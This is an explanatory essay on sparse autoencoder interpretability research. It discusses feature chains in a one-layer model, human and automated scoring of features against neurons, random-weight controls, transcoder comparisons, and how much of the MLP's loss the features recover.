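A model generates text by adding each new token to its input and predicting again. One feature can therefore promote a token that activates another feature at the next step. Bricken and colleagues found such chains throughout their model. They describe most of these chains using A/0, the smallest autoencoder run, where each chain involves only a few features.

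The simplest chain is a feature that triggers itself. A base64 feature promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which plausibly continue a base64 string. If the model produces one of them, the feature fires again and promotes more base64 tokens.

Two features are enough to produce names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, which programmers often use for constants. A/0/207 fires on text in capitals, such as "ARRAY", and makes an underscore more likely to come next. A/0/358 fires on the underscore and makes another word in capitals more likely, which makes A/0/207 fire again.

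Characters split across tokens, like those in Arabic, produce a similar alternation. The tokenizer typically splits a Tamil character into a prefix, which roughly identifies the script, and a suffix, which identifies the character. One feature fires on the prefix and makes suffixes more likely, and another fires on the suffix and makes the next prefix more likely. Chinese is more complicated because many common characters have their own tokens while others are split. But two features are enough here as well, one for prefixes and one for both suffixes and whole characters, because either a suffix or a whole character can come before a new prefix or a new whole character.

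The team's main example is a cycle of four features that produces HTML, the code that defines the structure of web pages. HTML marks each element with a tag in angle brackets, such as `<div>` for a section of the page. A typical output is `<div>`, a new line, two tabs and `<span>`. The table shows the cycle for that string.

| Token | Feature that fires | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
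| `<` | A/0/20, for `<` in HTML | A tag name, such as `div` |
| `div` | A/0/0, for tag names | `>` |
| `>` | A feature for the end of a tag | Whitespace |
| New line and two tabs | A feature for whitespace | `<` |
| `<` | A/0/20 again | A tag name, such as `span` |
| `span` | A/0/0 again | `>` |

The same symbol can belong to a different chain in another context. Logs of Internet Relay Chat, an old text-messaging system, put usernames in angle brackets, as in `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`. The model has a separate set of features for these logs.

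In runs with many more features, such as A/4, the team also found a chain of features that appears to reproduce part of a memorized phrase, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase is a standard disclaimer in open-source software licenses, and the model probably saw it many times in training. Each feature is almost always either on or off, and responds to a very specific point in the phrase. The team was surprised to find anything so narrow in a model with 512 neurons, though they expect the mechanism to be noisy.

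### How far the comparison with automata goes

Bricken and colleagues call these chains "finite state automata", in quotation marks. A finite state automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The features resemble such states, but they connect through the generated text. One feature changes the logits, the model samples a token, and the next feature fires only after that.

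These features fit together because patterns follow one another in the text the model learned to predict, not because the model learned to make the features work together. The team suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has generated itself, could produce features that adapt to each other.

The diagrams are also simplified. For example, after a tag name, A/0/0 sometimes promotes an attribute such as `href`, which gives a link's address, and the four-feature diagram omits what happens next. In larger autoencoder runs, these features split into more specific ones and the chains become much more complex.

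Bricken and colleagues do not report transition rates, or how often each feature in a chain leads to the next. These rates matter because a small difference can greatly change how long a pattern lasts. If a base64 feature had a 90% chance of triggering itself at each step, a run of base64 would last ten tokens on average, but at 99% it would last a hundred. They also do not report how much of each transition depends on the feature. Attention and the direct path from the current token to the next also affect the logits, so `div` might often follow `<` even without A/0/20. A researcher could test this by generating text with and without the first feature and counting how often the second one fires.

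In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found a more detailed version of the HTML pattern without using autoencoders. They studied Pythia-14M, another small language model trained on the Pile. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they estimated how each attention head would respond if the token became slightly more common in that context, then grouped tokens that produced similar responses. Several of the 510 groups correspond to successive parts of an HTML tag, including the attributes missing from the A/0 diagram. There are separate groups for `class`, for `href`, and for the equals sign and quotation mark that follow.

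The similarity suggests that the HTML pattern is not an artifact of sparse autoencoders. But both models trained on the same dataset, and this could explain some of the similarity. Gordon and colleagues link two groups when tokens from one often appear earlier in the contexts of the other, so the links partly reflect the order of HTML. Their example also includes a dependency that the four-feature cycle leaves out. To close a tag correctly, a model has to use the name in the opening tag, which may be many tokens earlier.

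## How to compare typical features with neurons

The four case studies do not show how interpretable a typical feature is, so Bricken and colleagues scored randomly selected features from run A/1 and randomly selected neurons from the model, first by hand and then with a language model.

Towards Monosemanticity left out 460 of the 4,096 features. 168 were dead, never firing in a sample of 100 million tokens, and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team had the impression that almost none of these very rare features were interpretable, so leaving them out raises the average score. It probably changes the median much less. Even if all 460 had scored zero, the median of all 4,096 features would have been at about the 44th percentile of the remaining features. Other autoencoders may have many more features of this kind. In Nanda's replication, more than half fired on fewer than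 one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights as each other.

### A human rater's scores

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. An activation interval is one of 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the strongest activation. The team sampled the whole range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the examples that activate them most strongly.

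Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the activations in all the intervals and the tokens that the feature or neuron promotes. He then gave points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fit it (0 to 3)
- whether a gap in effect size separated the promoted tokens that fit from those that didn't (0 or 1)
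- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The highest possible total is 14, even though the maximum scores for the items add up to 15. The one point for a gap is available only if some promoted tokens don't fit the interpretation, which rules out full marks on the previous item.

The team considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, and the median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Stronger activations fit the interpretations better than weaker ones, as they had for the Arabic feature.

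The gap is very large, but only Jermyn, who had helped to design the rubric, scored these intervals, so we don't know how far two raters would agree. The team acknowledges that the sample was small because the work was slow. Although the scoring was blind, Jermyn may have been able to tell neurons from features, since neurons in this model fire on far more tokens. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test on a larger model, and their rater correctly identified 86% of the neurons, mainly from the size and variability of their activations.

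Evenly spaced intervals can also misrepresent a feature's usual activations. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes a later Anthropic paper for showing examples from such intervals without giving the share of activations in each. If 90% of a feature's activations were in the lowest of the 11 intervals, equal sampling would take only one example in 11 from there, and the median interval would describe the feature's strong activations much better than its usual ones. This matters less to someone who wants to know what drives the model's predictions, because strong activations affect them most.

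### Automated scores

The team used Anthropic's language model Claude 2 to score more features than Jermyn could. Claude first wrote an explanation of when each feature fires, based on 49 short examples. Ten examples came from the feature's strongest activations and 24 from the rest of its range. Five were random text, and the last ten contained the feature's top tokens in other contexts. For a feature that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, those ten would show "the" in other kinds of text.

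In a new conversation, Claude received the explanation and 60 unseen examples of nine tokens each. It predicted the feature's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave 540 predictions per feature. The score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations, which measures how closely they rank the tokens in the same order. A perfect match scores 1. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a score of 0.

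Features scored significantly higher than neurons. Claude sometimes failed to mark where its explanation began and ended, so the prediction step received all of its reasoning, which could include specific words that activated the feature or neuron. This happened for 13% of features and 19% of neurons, but it didn't significantly change the scores, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the difference.

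The team also tested whether Claude could use the explanations to predict which tokens a feature promotes. They gave Claude 100 tokens, half random and half from among those the feature promotes most, and asked which could plausibly come next when the feature fires. They left out the ten most promoted tokens because Claude had seen them when it wrote the explanation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The median for neurons was only 53%, which suggests that a minority of fairly clear neurons raised their average.

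The activation scores depend heavily on the choice of test examples. Half of the 60 examples came from places where the feature fires, a far higher share than in ordinary text. When the team reweighted the tokens to match their natural frequencies, many feature scores fell almost to zero.

This happened because a typical feature fires on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. After reweighting, nearly all the weight is on text where the feature is off, so false alarms can far outnumber correct predictions even when their rate is low. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its explanation picks out all of those tokens but also 1% of the others. There would be about 100 false alarms for every correct prediction, and the correlation would be only about 0.1. Neurons' scores fell less, probably because neurons fire much more often.

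The team calls reweighting the principled correction, but warns that it favors explanations that describe what a feature doesn't fire on. The original scores show that Claude's explanations capture real differences among examples chosen to include many activations, but not that someone could use an explanation to find a feature's activations in ordinary text. The reweighted scores suggest that such attempts would often fail.

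### Controls with random weights

Bricken and colleagues tested how far these scores reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. They shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed the structure that training had produced, and then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

The shuffled model's features had a higher median activation score than the real model's. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to explain and predict. The team then set aside every feature whose 20 strongest examples all peaked on the same token. Among the rest, the real model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as poorly as neurons.

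In the test on promoted tokens, median accuracy was 74% for the real model's features and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled model's. Jermyn's ratings also favored the real features. Some of the shuffled model's features scored zero, like most neurons, while the others made sense but scored lower than the real ones. The rubric accounts for part of that difference. The shuffled model promotes arbitrary tokens, so even a perfectly clear single-token feature in it could score no more than 11, which is below the real model's median.

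Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, say that the 2023 scores effectively distinguish random from trained models. That is true of the scores for promoted tokens, but the appendix to the 2023 paper reports the opposite ranking for the median activation score.

Their own experiments suggest that the problem is widespread. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a test called fuzzing. In this test, a language model reads an explanation of a feature and some text with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In many settings, trained and random models scored about the same, and the gap was smaller in the larger models. Scores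 fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. An autoencoder seems able to find explainable features as long as each token has a consistent vector, whether or not the model has been trained.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, much like those in the shuffled one-layer model. An automated score is therefore more informative alongside a count of how many different tokens activate the feature.

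Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 200 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which of 100 passages would activate the features. Accuracy was 0.87 for partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The close match came from the mildest restriction, which kept each feature's direction near a random starting point. The cosine similarity between the two had to be at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction could still learn a component of length up to 0.6 at right angles to its starting point. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was trained without restriction. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The close match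 mainly shows that a good automated score doesn't confirm a feature's direction. Logit weights and ablations both depend on that direction, so they need their own tests.

### Giving neurons a fairer test

Features also scored higher than neurons in a model with more than one layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the automated comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, using Claude 3 Opus to write the explanations and make the predictions. A random sample of 100 features again scored significantly higher than 100 neurons. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

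But these comparisons count every activation of a neuron, however weak, while an autoencoder's training removes most weak activations from its features. Ye and colleagues removed weak neuron activations too, keeping only the ten strongest at each token. They compared these with the features of a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder. The table gives their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Unit | Automated score | Variance explained | Rated interpretable, out of 50 |
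|---|---|---|---|
| All neuron activations | 0.71 | 100% | 14 |
| Ten strongest neuron activations | 0.77 | 16% | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 70% | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 64% | 27 |

Dropping the weaker activations closed about 85% of the gap in automated scores between neurons and autoencoder features, and about as much in Llama 3.1 8B. The drawback is that ten neurons reproduce far less of the layer's output than the autoencoder does. The automated scores also cover a narrow range, since even a version of Gemma with random weights scored 0.68.

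The last column comes from one of the authors, who rated 50 units of each kind without knowing their source. The rater could interpret only 15 of the autoencoder features, about the same as for neurons. These ratings aren't directly comparable with Jermyn's, because the rater used three broad categories and saw only the ten texts that activated each unit most, which probably raised the neurons' ratings. Still, they don't show the large gap found in the one-layer model. The rater could interpret 27 of the transcoder features, but 16 of those responded to surface patterns such as a particular word.

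Arora and colleagues, who explained subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons, found that some earlier studies had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the activations inside the MLP. Using the activations, as Towards Monosemanticity did, made the explanations about 100 times smaller. This is evidence about how few neurons a behavior requires, but a short list of neurons may still be hard to understand.

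Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found neurons comparable to learned features only at their strongest activations, tested monosemanticity more directly with an automated measure of how easy a unit's activating passages are to distinguish. When the passages came from the whole range of activation, neurons in Gemma 3 4B did clearly worse than transcoder features. The 2023 team had tried to expose the same weakness by scoring every interval. Shabalin and Piotrowski did no systematic human evaluation, so it is unclear whether people would see the same pattern.

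Transcoders also seem better than neurons at representing rare, specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the feature was active on the phrase itself in the example that activated it most strongly, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

### Do learned features match single neurons?

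In Nanda's replication, a single neuron explained only 4% of features well, another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread densely over many. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many more one-to-one matches between features and neurons in the transcoders they studied. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the share of features that matched a neuron rose from 6% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. These features accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

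Both findings could be right, because the methods and models are very different. Nanda's sparse autoencoder received neuron activations and reproduced them. A transcoder receives the input to the MLP and predicts its output, so it has to replace the neurons' computation, and copying some neurons is one way to do that. The newer models also have many layers, and the matches are common only in the later half, which has no equivalent in a single-layer model.

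The neurons also differ. In the 2023 model, a neuron's activation was never negative. The newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers to get each activation, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, which makes it easier for a feature to match a single unit. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 such units in a layer, compared with 512 neurons in the 2023 model.

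Their results also complicate the earlier finding that features were more reproducible than neurons across models A and B. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points and looked for features with similar weights in both. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. In transcoders with a million features, only 22,000 reappeared. The 2023 comparison used activations instead of weights, so the results don't directly conflict, but many transcoder features that don't match a neuron may depend on the training run.

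### How much of the MLP the features cover

Even if every feature were easy to understand, together they might miss much of what the MLP does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the real neuron activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the model's loss with its loss when they set the activations to zero:

share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with MLP zeroed − original loss)

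Using A/1's reconstruction avoided 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the MLP. For example, if removing the MLP raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0, using the reconstruction instead would give a loss of 3.21. For A/5, the largest run, the figure was 94.5%.

The team warns that these percentages are probably too generous. Setting the MLP's activations to zero may damage the model especially badly, which makes any replacement look good by comparison. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new model with a small MLP. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require more features than the last. The 79% includes the contribution of every feature, interpretable or not.

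Reconstructing a model's activations more accurately doesn't always preserve its predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a simple linear correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones than they did with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately.

Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter measure, which would replace each feature's activations with those a language model predicts from the feature's explanation. The share of loss recovered would then reflect only what the explanations capture. They estimated that a simple version for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for a single 4,096-token passage.
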